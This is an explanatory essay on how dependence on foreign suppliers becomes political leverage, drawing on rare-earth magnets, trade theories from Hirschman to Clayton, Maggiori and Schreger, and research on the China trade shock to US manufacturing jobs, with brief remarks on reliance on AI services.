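# Dependence on a supplier as political leverage: manufacturing between the United States and China, and reliance on AI

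## What it means to depend on a supplier

A country depends on a foreign supplier when losing that supplier would harm it because it has no good replacement. This matters in politics as well as in business, since a government that can stop a shipment can ask for something in return for letting it through. The United States and China now depend on each other in this way. American factories need minerals and components that China refines or makes, Chinese industry needs advanced chips and aircraft engines from the United States, and each government has at times withheld what the other needs. People have begun to worry about relying on AI systems for the same reason, since many users reach them over the internet and the developer can switch them off.

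Whether the supplier gets its way is a separate question, and the value of the trade is a poor guide to the answer, as a part in an ordinary car shows.

### A magnet and a car

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements, some of them essential to strong permanent magnets. They are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate and refine. The elements are chemically similar, so separating them takes hundreds of successive steps, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026). Carmakers use the magnets in small electric motors throughout a vehicle. Deccan Herald's *Auto companies in full panic over rare earths bottleneck* mentions dozens of components, including side mirrors, stereo speakers and oil pumps.

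The rare earths in a car cost very little. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that follows energy and mineral supplies, calculated in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* that a tripling of rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. A tripling adds twice the original cost, so rare earths must account for about 0.05% of the car's cost, or $20 in a $40,000 car. They make up around 40% of the cost of a magnet, which puts all the magnets in that car at roughly $50 and the one in a seat or wiper motor at perhaps a few dollars. Electric cars need more, because magnets also sit in the motor that drives the wheels. An executive of the rare earth producer Lynas told S&P Global that the figure averages about $200 per Tesla, around 0.3% of the selling price.

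A carmaker can't finish a car without a few dollars' worth of magnets. According to Ford Authority's *Ford Plants Shut Down for Weeks Over Rare Earth Magnet Shortage* (2025), the Explorer has magnets in its brakes, steering, power seats and fuel injectors, and Ford stopped building it in Chicago when Chinese export licensing held up magnets in 2025 and a supplier to the plant ran out. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, spoke of plants shut for three weeks, but the damage in Chicago was smaller than that suggests because Ford moved an idle week it had already planned.

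Over a few weeks, a factory has to combine its parts in fixed proportions. Economists call this Leontief production and write it as

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where each x is the quantity of a part on hand and each a is the quantity that one car needs. The scarcest part sets the output, and its price appears nowhere in the formula. If steering motors arrive at 40% of the usual rate, the plant builds 40% of the usual number of cars while engines and tyres for the rest pile up. Nor do most car plants have much stock to fall back on. They receive parts daily and use them at once, as Kelley Blue Book's *Rare Earth Mineral Fight Disrupting Car Production* explains.

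A whole country can also lose far more from a supply cut than it spends on the supply. The United States imported $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, excluding finished magnets, according to the US Geological Survey's chapter *Rare Earths* (2026). Bogmans and colleagues estimated that losing 80% of all rare earth inputs, including magnets, would reduce American GDP by 1.5% over horizons of less than a year. That is about $450 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. They present this as a stress scenario, not a forecast, but even a tenth of that loss would far exceed the import bill.

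### Dependence, sensitivity and vulnerability

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of dependence in 1945, as part of a wider argument about how states use trade for power. He described a country's gain from trade as the part of its well-being that "it is in the power of its trading partners to take away". A country therefore depends on trade exactly as much as it gains from it, because it would lose that gain if the trading stopped. The worry is much older. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, reviewed several centuries of usage, including a seventeenth-century reference to depending on foreign countries for hemp, and concluded that writers on world affairs had mostly used "dependence" to mean a relationship that would be harmful to break.

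By that definition, the size of a trade flow is a poor measure of dependence. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter first published in 1977, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) compare a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of equal value. Only the oil importer would suffer much if its supply were interrupted. Interdependence means that each side depends on the other, though rarely to the same degree.

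Keohane and Nye also distinguish sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before the affected side has adapted, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adapted as well as it can. Suppose two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise may hurt them equally at first, but if one can turn to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, the first will soon be hurt less. Substitution, which means replacing a lost supplier or input with another or doing without it, reduces the harm. A high import share is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability than people often assume. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, when Keohane and Nye were writing, and they point out that this figure does not indicate how vulnerable the country was without an estimate of the time and money substitutes would require.

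For rare earths, the two quantities may be very different. In the model that gave the 1.5% loss, the loss shrinks to an average of 0.006% of GDP across six countries once firms have had more than five years to adjust. Nearly all of the difference comes from one assumption about how easily firms can substitute for rare earths, so the long-run figure is only as reliable as that assumption. Adaptation also takes political will. American efforts to write a new energy policy after the 1973 oil shock slowed for lack of domestic agreement, and a country that could adapt but doesn't will continue to bear the losses.

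Baldwin thought it confusing to call sensitivity a form of dependence, since two economies can react strongly to each other even if neither would lose much by ending trade with the other. He has a point about the word, but the distinction is still useful because a threat works on a government in the early months of a shortage, and those months may be long enough for the supplier to get what it wants.

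### Asymmetry, chokepoints and leverage

When two sides depend on each other, their threats can cancel out. Baldwin retells a story by the British writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Neither man can use force on the other, because both would drown.

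In most trading relationships, one side would lose more than the other if the relationship ended. Keohane and Nye expect influence to come mostly from this asymmetry. Their example is the grain trade of 1972 to 1975. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, so the United States was sensitive to the trade. But if the sales stopped, the United States could store the unsold grain, accept lower prices at home or give more away as food aid, while the main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

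A chokepoint is a stage of supply that most users depend on and one party controls. According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a good is vulnerable to being cut off when it is essential, has few substitutes, and has a supply concentrated enough for an adversary to interfere with. The paper cites the nitrates that Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Chile was the world's main source, and the British navy stood between Chile and Germany. Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence*, apply the idea of a chokepoint to networks from which a state with the right jurisdiction can shut out its adversaries, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

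Governments now tend to use a chokepoint through export controls, rules that ban a sale abroad or require a government licence for it. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can slow down or speed up applications, or approve some customers and not others.

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decisions by threatening to withhold something it depends on. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger define power similarly, as the ability to induce a government or firm to do what it would otherwise not want to do. A supplier that shuts down a dozen car plants by withholding its goods, but gets nothing in return, has done damage without exercising leverage.

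### From reliance to concession

Between a line in the trade statistics and a political effect lie four steps:

1. The buyer relies on the supplier.
2. A cut-off would be costly to the buyer.
3. The supplier can bear its own loss, and so can credibly threaten.
4. The buyer concedes something.

Reliance on a supplier may be smaller than it looks, or occur somewhere unexpected. The United States was 67% net import reliant for most rare earths in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, yet its leading domestic use for them was in catalysts, not magnets. Ford had trouble because one of its suppliers ran out of magnets, and a magnet that enters the country inside a finished motor does not appear in the rare earth import figures. Economists trace this indirect reliance with input-output tables, which record what each industry in each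 country buys from every other industry.

A buyer that relies heavily on a supplier may still suffer little for a while if supplies are cut off, provided it has a large stockpile. The IEA estimates that stockpiling a year of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China combined would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. That is small compared with any of the loss estimates, so the lack of such stockpiles seems to be due more to neglect than to necessity.

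The supplier's own loss from withholding a good varies greatly from good to good. Withholding rare earths costs the supplier little because the whole world market is small, at about $6 billion for the oxides and $25 billion for permanent magnets in 2024, according to Bogmans and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly interpreted China's bans on niche metals as an attempt to hurt strategic industries at acute points without disrupting wider commodity markets. By contrast, in Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, analysts of the Chinese economy describe batteries as a chokepoint with far higher stakes. A government also has to keep domestic support for the restrictions, since exporters who lose sales will lobby to get them back.

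Getting the concession is the least certain step. Keohane and Nye warn that "a lot is often lost in the translation" from resources into results, and one reason they give is that the weaker party may care more and endure more, as North Vietnam did against the United States. The target can also retaliate. Japan was vulnerable to the American embargo of 1940 and 1941, and responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

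### What each country supplies

China's leverage as a supplier comes from refined minerals, components and finished goods. According to the IEA, China accounted for 60% of the mining of rare earths for magnets in 2024, 91% of the refining and 94% of magnet production. A country that opens its own mine can therefore still send the ore to China for refining. China's share of refining began to slip, to 85% in 2025, as new plants started up in the United States and Malaysia, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA* (2026). The Sinica Podcast analysts see more durable leverage in the hundreds of intermediate goods from China that most people never think about.

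The United States supplies advanced chips, chip-design software, and aircraft engines. The blogger urbanomics writes in *Countering China's weaponisation of its manufacturing dominance* that more than 60% of the components in China's own passenger jet, the C919, are imported, including engines and flight controls. Urbanomics adds that several Western chokepoints, including jet engines, work only if allied governments act together. The United States also has a large consumer market, which its government can threaten to close just as it can threaten to stop exports.

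Whether the United States or China has more leverage is disputed. In October 2025, President Trump declared that American "Monopoly positions" were much stronger than China's (Fortune, 2025), though he was bargaining at the time. An article in War on the Rocks similarly concluded that if both countries applied as much pressure as they could, the American chokepoint on semiconductors would outlast China's on rare earths.

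A company that uses an AI model on the developer's servers needs the developer's continued permission. A company that downloads the parameters of an open-weight model can run it without that permission, so its position is closer to owning a machine than to renting one.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the four steps comes from several sources. Economic history explains how the reliance arose, and trade statistics and input-output tables measure it. Simulations estimate the economic losses from a cut-off, often for the supplier as well as the buyer, but their results depend on assumptions about how easily firms can find substitutes. Records of buyers who lost a supplier help test those assumptions and show how long it took to replace the supplier.

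None of this shows whether dependence leads to concessions. For that, one has to look at disputes. A single recent case offers plenty of detail, but two governments in a trade fight usually threaten each other over several things at once, so it is hard to tell which threat led to which concession. Comparing many disputes helps with that problem but adds another, because governments choose when to threaten, and a threat that works in private may leave no trace in the data.

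There is much less evidence about dependence on AI. Cases in which users lost access to a model show sensitivity, the immediate harm from the loss. Experiments that test people's skills after a period of using AI are relevant to vulnerability, because the closest substitute for an AI system is often a person who can still do the work.

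## Theories of when dependence gives power

Hirschman wrote his 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, with Germany's recent trade drive into south-eastern Europe in mind. He thought trade served national power in two ways, which he called the supply effect and the influence effect. The supply effect is that trade makes a country richer and better supplied, including for war. The influence effect, which is the subject of most later theories of dependence, is that a government can threaten to interrupt trade with its partners.

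A large country gains influence over a small one because trade between them is a much larger share of the small country's total trade. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports and supplied more than half of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1% or 2% of German trade. German buyers could have found another source of tobacco far more easily than Bulgarian growers could have replaced the German market.

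In Hirschman's account, a country finds it hard to give up a trading partner if it gains a lot from the trade, if adjusting would be slow and painful, and if powerful groups at home live off the trade. Those groups will lobby for good relations with the partner even if no one has made a threat. Hirschman thought that power was "potentially inherent" in ordinary trade between big and small countries, so the dominant country doesn't need to plan for it.

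Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated their trade was. The modern version adds up the squares of the partners' shares, so a country with five equal partners scores 0.20, and one that does 80% of its trade with a single partner and 5% with each of four others scores 0.65. The index doesn't measure how easily a country could replace each partner, which was central to his argument. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) criticize Hirschman and nearly everyone after him for using observed trade flows as a stand-in for how replaceable partners are.

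The sociologist Richard Emerson put the same idea in a general form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which is about people and groups as much as states. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A provides, and shrinks as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. Emerson described four ways the relationship can become more equal. B can learn to want the thing less, as a carmaker does by designing motors without rare earths, or can find another source. B can also make itself more useful to A, or join with A's other customers so that A has nobody else to deal with. But Emerson's equation is close to a definition. It describes the power A could have, not whether A ever gains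 anything from it.

### Vulnerability and network hubs

Keohane and Nye brought this reasoning into the study of world politics in 1977. They thought vulnerability was a better guide to power than sensitivity because a government under pressure can change its policy. For example, the United States was highly sensitive in the late 1960s to foreign governments exchanging their dollars for gold. But those governments had less power over the United States than its sensitivity suggested, because it could end the exchange, as President Nixon did in August 1971.

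A threat that relies on sensitivity alone therefore tends to provoke a countermove. Keohane and Nye ranked military force above economic vulnerability as a source of power, and vulnerability above sensitivity, but they also thought states lose more by using the stronger sources. This helps explain why governments often begin with a short disruption even when they would lose a long contest.

In *Power and Interdependence Revisited* (1987), Keohane and Nye objected to readers who had taken their 1977 book, *Power and Interdependence*, as optimistic. They had not predicted that interdependence would lead to cooperation, and they considered it inseparable from potential power. They thought governments want the gains from trade while keeping as much autonomy as they can.

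Hirschman, Emerson, and Keohane and Nye mostly considered dependence between two parties. Farrell and Newman, who introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article, start from the shape of the whole network. Banks join the payment messaging system that other banks already use, so one system grows until almost all banks are on it. A government with legal authority over that system then has power over countries with which it may trade very little.

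"Weaponized Interdependence," by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, distinguishes two ways a state can use a hub in an economic network. The first is surveillance, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly compelled SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, to hand over financial data. The second is denying access, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. In 2012, SWIFT cut off sanctioned Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Surveillance is an odd case for a theory of leverage, because the watching government gets what it wants without asking the target to concede anything.

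To use a hub as leverage, a government also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators obey. Much of the internet's infrastructure is in the United States. Farrell and Newman found that the US government had used it heavily for surveillance but had mostly refrained from cutting anyone off, partly because its institutions were not designed for that.

### Wagner's objection

All of these accounts assume that the less dependent side has some bargaining power left over for politics. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1988) argued that this does not follow from being less dependent. He reasoned that a country that needs a deal less will get better terms, but that it uses up its bargaining advantage in getting them.

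Suppose that a large country and a small one can divide 100 a year if they agree to trade. If they fail to agree, the large country can earn 40 elsewhere and the small country nothing. The Nash solution, a common prediction in bargaining theory, is that the two sides will split equally whatever they gain beyond their alternatives, provided each side values each extra unit of money equally. Here they jointly gain 60, so the large country gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the small country gets 30. The large country gets more because it has a better alternative to trading.

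Suppose that a large country and a small country would each lose 30 if trade between them ended, and that the large country wants the small country's vote at the United Nations. The vote is worth 10 to the large country and would cost the small country 15. On the usual view of dependence, the large country can get the vote by threatening to end the trade, because the small country would rather lose 15 than 30. But the large country would also lose 30 if it carried out the threat. If it could get another 15 out of the small country, it should take the 15 in cash instead of a vote worth only 10. If it can't get more cash, asking for the vote won't improve its bargaining position.

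The two sides can make a deal only if the vote is worth more to the large country than it costs the small one. Say it is worth 10 to the large country and costs the small one 6. If the large country offers 8 in better terms of trade, it ends up with 70 − 8 + 10 = 72 and the small country with 30 + 8 − 6 = 32, so each is 2 better off. The large country has bought the vote with better terms of trade, and the small country could likewise buy a political favour by accepting worse ones. This is why Wagner concluded that the chance of turning trade into influence doesn't depend on how asymmetric the relationship is, or on which side the asymmetry favours.

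Wagner's conclusion requires only that bargainers don't pass up a deal that would make both better off, so it doesn't depend on the Nash solution. He also thought that a world of many countries would support the conventional view even less, since the target could turn to other partners.

German trade in the 1930s fits Hirschman's account fairly well. Germany paid more than world prices for eastern European exports, and some of Hirschman's readers thought these subsidies were the real source of its influence. Hirschman had insisted that Germany didn't need them to gain influence. If they were necessary, Germany was buying influence, and a rich country that the region did not depend on could have done the same.

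### Threats that were never priced in

Wagner's reasoning is sound for two governments that have already bargained over everything, but in most trade, firms buy and sell at market prices. The price a motor maker pays for magnets doesn't reflect what a stopped car plant would cost. The buyer therefore keeps most of the benefit of the trade, and the supplier's government can later threaten to take that benefit away.

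Wagner allowed for this, observing in a note that a large state that sets its tariffs to extract the most it can from trade cannot use that trade for political influence. A state that extracts less than it could therefore still has something to bargain with. The objection still holds in a weaker form, though, because a government that wants a political concession must give up the money it could have made from higher prices.

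Wagner conceded that when consumers face a sudden shortage, as with oil, a foreign supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power, especially if the importing country's government is rationing the good. His prediction that the needier side gets worse terms also assumes that both sides are equally patient, which may not be true. A government facing an election might give in over a shortage that its economy could easily outlast. So sensitivity matters more in a crisis than Keohane and Nye's ranking suggests.

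Another reply is that a government can make threats that no firm can. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that a dominant country's power comes from coordinating threats across separate economic relationships. A chip firm can refuse to sell chips and a bank can refuse to clear payments, but only a government can tell a foreign company that it will lose both unless it stops dealing with a third party. The bank and the chip firm never negotiated over that joint threat, so their prices can't reflect it.

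On the choice of targets, Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant country gains by demanding something that costs the targeted firm little but is worth a lot to the dominant country. A European bank might lose a small amount of business by dropping one sanctioned client, while the US government cares a lot about isolating that client. Wagner said this kind of exchange could work, but here the bank bears only part of the loss, and its own country, which may bear the rest, isn't a party to the bargain. The dominant country would give up some of this advantage if it coerced that country's government directly.

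Wagner's model also leaves out the domestic lobbies in Hirschman's theory, because it treats each government as a single bargainer with settled preferences. However, Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) raised a doubt about his own theory. The dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly, while the dominant country treats it as a minor matter, so the dependent country may work harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep its hold.

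There is some evidence that shifts in dependence have political effects. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a model by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang that tests Hirschman's predictions. Liu and Yang found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, although Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate that the United States is more powerful than China. Liu and Yang also found that when one country's power over another rises, the two negotiate more. This is some evidence against the view that the market has already absorbed the asymmetry, but it does not show that the negotiations lead to concessions.

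### How a dominant state extracts concessions

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model these ideas as a game with a fixed order of moves. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies on its own industries. Next, a single dominant state, the hegemon, makes take-it-or-leave-it demands of foreign firms, threatening to cut off the inputs it controls. The firms accept or refuse, and then all firms produce.

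A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hegemon's inputs, T is the cost of the demand, and V₀ is its profit from the next best arrangement without those inputs. The hegemon can therefore demand up to V − V₀, which leaves the firm no better off than if it had refused. Suppose a firm earns 100 with imported components and 60 with domestic ones. The hegemon can ask for anything that costs the firm up to 40, whether in money, trade restrictions or political favours.

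The hegemon has a reason to widen that gap before making any demands. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a country like China may gain power by subsidising its manufactured exports, because cheap imports keep foreign rivals too small to be good substitutes. A hegemon may therefore keep its prices low where a textbook exporter with market power would raise them, deliberately leaving unused the market power that Wagner expected a state to exploit.

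The target's government can anticipate this, and it cares mainly about V₀, since that is all its firms will keep. Suppose it supports domestic suppliers until firms can earn 80 without the hegemon, but this lowers what they earn with imported components from 100 to 95. The hegemon can now demand only 15. The target's firms keep 80 instead of 60, so the target gains if the support costs less than 20. But total profits fall by 5, even before subtracting the cost of the support.

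In the simplest version of the model, which is about financial services, each country bars its firms entirely from using the hegemon's system. If firms used it, the hegemon would take all the gains, and the domestic system would stay small and inefficient. Every country ends up worse off than if no country could coerce another. The hegemon would do better by committing in advance to limit its demands, for example through an international organisation, so that others keep trading with it. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome. In their general model, the same motive pushes countries towards separation, but the separation is not always complete.

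In this model, the hegemon loses nothing by carrying out its threat, because each firm it might punish is tiny. That assumption is reasonable for a single bank shut out of the dollar system, but it poorly describes the United States cutting off China, or the reverse, where the loss to the side making the threat is often the main reason to doubt it. The model also has only one hegemon, so the target never makes a threat in return. For both reasons, the formula is best read as an upper limit on what a supplier could demand.

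### Why the last few points of market share matter

The height of that ceiling depends heavily on the supplier's share of the market. Clayton and colleagues use a standard trade model in which buyers combine several suppliers' versions of an input. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If s is 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces the relative quantity bought from it by about 3%.

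In this model the cost index P of the input, meaning the cost of the cheapest combination that does a given job, satisfies

P^(1−s) = the sum over suppliers of aₖ pₖ^(1−s)

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ reflects how useful its version is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term in the sum divided by the total. Removing a supplier with share w therefore leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum. The cost index rises by the factor

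(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

When the elasticity s is 3, the exponent is −1/2, so losing a supplier with half the market multiplies the cost by 1/√0.5, or 1.41. The factor is 3.16 for a supplier with 90% of the market and 4.47 for one with 95%. The table also shows the factors for elasticities of 6, which Clayton and colleagues use for goods, and 1.78, which they use for financial services.

| Share of the lost supplier | s = 6 (goods) | s = 3 | s = 1.78 (finance) |
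|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.43 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 2.58 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 3.16 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 4.47 | 46.6 |

In the middle column, each percentage point between 90% and 95% adds about eight times as much to the factor as each point between 50% and 85%. A buyer that gets 10% of an input elsewhere already has a working relationship it can expand, while one that gets 5% elsewhere has half as much to build on.

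Buyers can therefore gain a lot of security by moving a small part of their spending away from a dominant supplier. If one buyer's spending had followed China's share of magnet rare earth refining down from 91% to 85%, and s were 3, the factor would have dropped from 3.33 to 2.58. A newcomer that takes this spending gains less power than the dominant supplier loses. In finance, if a group of countries' share fell from 90% to 80%, its factor would fall from 19.1 to 7.9, while a newcomer that took those 10 percentage points would have a factor of only 1.14.

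The calculation assumes that other suppliers' prices stay the same. This is reasonable for one small country, whose extra orders would barely affect the world market. But if a supplier with 90% of the world market cut off everybody, the remaining producers would get more orders than they could fill, and prices would rise far more than the table indicates. The formula also covers only imports, so it overstates the risk to a country with large domestic production.

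The formula is also a poor guide to the first weeks of a shortage. If the price of the $20 of rare earths in a $40,000 car were multiplied by 4.47, the car would cost $69 more, which no government would make concessions to avoid. But the formula requires s to be greater than 1, and in those weeks a carmaker can hardly substitute at all. Clayton and colleagues intend the formula for the medium run, after firms have rearranged their purchases as well as they can.

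### Whether interdependence keeps the peace

An older tradition holds that countries that depend on each other will avoid fighting because both would lose the trade. Norman Angell made the best-known case for this in *The Great Illusion* (1910), arguing that conquest could no longer be profitable in a connected economy. Realists in international relations reply that dependence on foreign supplies makes a state insecure and gives it a motive to seize those supplies.

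The liberal argument is incomplete even if its premises are true. A rival may demand more from a government known to fear losing its trade, and two governments that each expect the other to back down can still end up in a fight. The damage a war would do makes both sides more eager to settle, but it doesn't determine the terms.

Historical data don't clearly support the liberal view. *Economic Interdependence*, a 1996 study by the political scientist Katherine Barbieri, covers pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, with 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. After allowing for shared borders, alliances, relative strength and whether both countries were democracies, she found that pairs with extensive economic ties were more likely to have militarised disputes. She found no effect on wars, but 14 wars are too few to rule one out. John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied the decades after 1950 and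 found that trade made disputes less likely.

Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), and in an earlier article, that dependence can lead to peace or conflict, depending on the trade a government expects in future. Current trade matters only as a clue to future trade. A highly dependent state that expects trade to continue has a strong reason to stay peaceful, but one that expects to be cut off may decide to fight while it still has the means. His clearest case is Japan in 1941, which relied on American oil and attacked after concluding that it would not get that oil back on terms it could accept.

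If Copeland is right, the danger of an export restriction can depend on whether the target thinks it can be negotiated away. His theory also implies a risk in preparing for coercion that Clayton and colleagues leave out. A country that builds its own supplies may convince its partner that the trade is going to end anyway. This is hard to test because expectations are less well recorded than shipments. Copeland reconstructed them from diplomatic documents, and a historian who knows that a government started a war can easily find pessimism in its papers.

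## How manufacturing moved from the United States to China

China supplied 3.1% of American imports in 1990 and 19.2% in 2020, according to *Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations*, a review by Caliendo and Parro (2022). Much of the growth began with reforms in China. In the 1980s the government opened special zones where foreign companies could import parts and export finished goods more cheaply. Later it relaxed the rules that tied workers to their home districts, and private firms displaced most state-owned ones. Between 1997 and 2002, more than half of China's exports were made by processing foreign inputs, often in foreign-owned plants.

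China accounts for 35% of world manufacturing by some measures, as the journalist Urban Lehner wrote in Asia Times in 2025. Shares that high usually refer to gross output, which counts a component again each time someone sells it inside a larger product. By value added, which counts only what each producer contributes, China's share is closer to 30% and the American share is about a sixth.

### The end of the yearly vote

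Expectations about future trade, which Copeland thought could decide whether states fight, also affect where companies build factories. Before 2000, a company thinking of moving production to China had to consider that the United States might sharply raise tariffs on Chinese goods in any year. American law set low tariffs for most trading partners, averaging 4% in 1999, and much higher ones, averaging 37%, for countries it classed as nonmarket economies. The high rates dated from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. China had paid the low rates since 1980, but its access to them had to be renewed every year. The House of Representatives voted to end that access in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not agree.

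In October 2000 Congress passed permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) with China, which took effect when China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The tariffs charged on Chinese goods hardly changed, but the risk of a sudden increase disappeared. A Mattel representative had told Congress that this risk might be small, but that a 70% duty on toys would be catastrophic. A commission that Congress had set up to track the law's effects counted more than eighty companies that announced they would shift production to China in the seven months after October 1, 2000.

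Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, used the difference between the two tariff rates to measure how much each industry's risk had fallen. An industry with a large gap (40 percentage points) lost about 8% more of its employment after PNTR than one with a smaller gap (23 points). They found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of PNTR in 1980. Most of the variation in the gap comes from rates set seventy years earlier, so Congress can't have chosen them to shield industries that were failing in 2000. But the method compares industries, so it doesn't show how many jobs the country lost in total.

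PNTR also explains only part of the rise in imports. Caliendo and Parro cite an estimate by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão that the reduction in uncertainty accounted for a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

### Comparing places

The best-known estimate of the jobs lost comes from Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated how much new Chinese competition each one faced:

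exposure of zone i = sum over industries j of (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in an industry, Lⱼ is national employment in that industry, Lᵢ is the zone's total employment and ΔMⱼ is the rise in imports from China. Suppose a zone has 2% of the country's furniture workers and furniture imports rise by $5 billion. Under the formula, the zone's share of that rise is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker if 50,000 people work there.

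Comparing exposure with job losses directly would understate the damage. When Americans want more furniture, imports and domestic furniture jobs can rise together. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict the growth in American imports. If Chinese furniture sales rise in all these countries at once, it is probably because Chinese factories have become more competitive. This correction, which also removes some measurement error, more than tripled the estimated effect.

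Autor and colleagues found that each extra $1,000 of imports from China per worker reduced the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing by 0.596 percentage points. Imports per worker rose by $1,839 between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.10 percentage points, or 55% of the actual decline. They then cut this estimate by about half, because they attributed only 48% of the variation in import growth to Chinese supply. They finally estimated that these imports eliminated 1.53 million manufacturing jobs from 1990 to 2007, which was about a fifth of the decline over the whole period and a quarter of the decline after 2000.

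The areas that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, which counts against the idea that imports merely followed an older decline. The estimate of manufacturing jobs lost nationally is less certain than the comparison between areas, because it assumes that trade with China did not change manufacturing employment in places with no exposure to it. Autor and colleagues also could not rule out that automation in all the rich countries had weakened the same industries.

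*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that Chinese competition directly eliminated 560,000 US manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011. When a furniture factory closes, suppliers such as sawmills and varnish makers also lose business. Including these effects, traced through input-output tables, raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate calculation based on local areas gave 2.4 million.

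The figures in some later summaries are less consistent. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* gives a loss of 1.5 to 2 million jobs from 2000 to 2007 and describes it as about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs. But official statistics put that decline at 3.4 million, a quarter of which is 850,000.

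Import competition levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that it had left employment rates and income per head in exposed areas lower even in 2019. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers over the two decades to 2019. Compared with areas of average exposure, areas one standard deviation above average lost additional manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of their initial working-age population, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. They also gained additional jobs in other sectors equal to 3.5% of that population, mostly after 2010.

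The gains mostly went to people other than those who had lost out. Many of the new jobs were in low-paid services, and young people starting work took a large share of them. Former manufacturing workers were more likely to stop working or take worse-paid jobs, and few moved away.

### The case for a smaller loss

In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) estimated that China's productivity growth eliminated 0.55 million American manufacturing jobs, or 16% of the decline from 2000 to 2007. Their model covers 22 sectors in 50 states and allows workers to change industry or state at a cost. They calculated how much China's productivity must have risen to cause the import growth that the 2013 study attributed to it, then ran the model without that rise for comparison. Cheaper Chinese inputs allowed construction and services to expand, and American welfare rose by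 0.2% overall. The effect on welfare in individual labour markets ranged from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 1%.

The model can capture gains that a comparison between places misses. But in the model, workers foresee the future perfectly and most eventually move to where the work is, while the workers in *Places versus people* mostly stayed where they were. Autor and colleagues concluded that their evidence favours models with less migration and longer spells without work. The model's estimate of 0.55 million lost manufacturing jobs is therefore more convincing than its description of what happened to the people who held them.

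Consumers gained from lower prices. Mary Amiti and colleagues, whose work Caliendo and Parro review, found that between 2000 and 2006 China's entry to the WTO lowered the price index of a typical American manufacturing industry by 8% relative to an industry with no direct exposure. Autor and colleagues accept that the country gained slightly overall, but calculate that many local areas became poorer on average, even under generous assumptions about the benefits of cheaper goods.

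Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, attribute about 40% of the loss of manufacturing jobs to sites that stayed open but switched to work such as research, management and wholesaling. These switches were far more common on the West Coast and in large cities than in much of the Midwest and the South.

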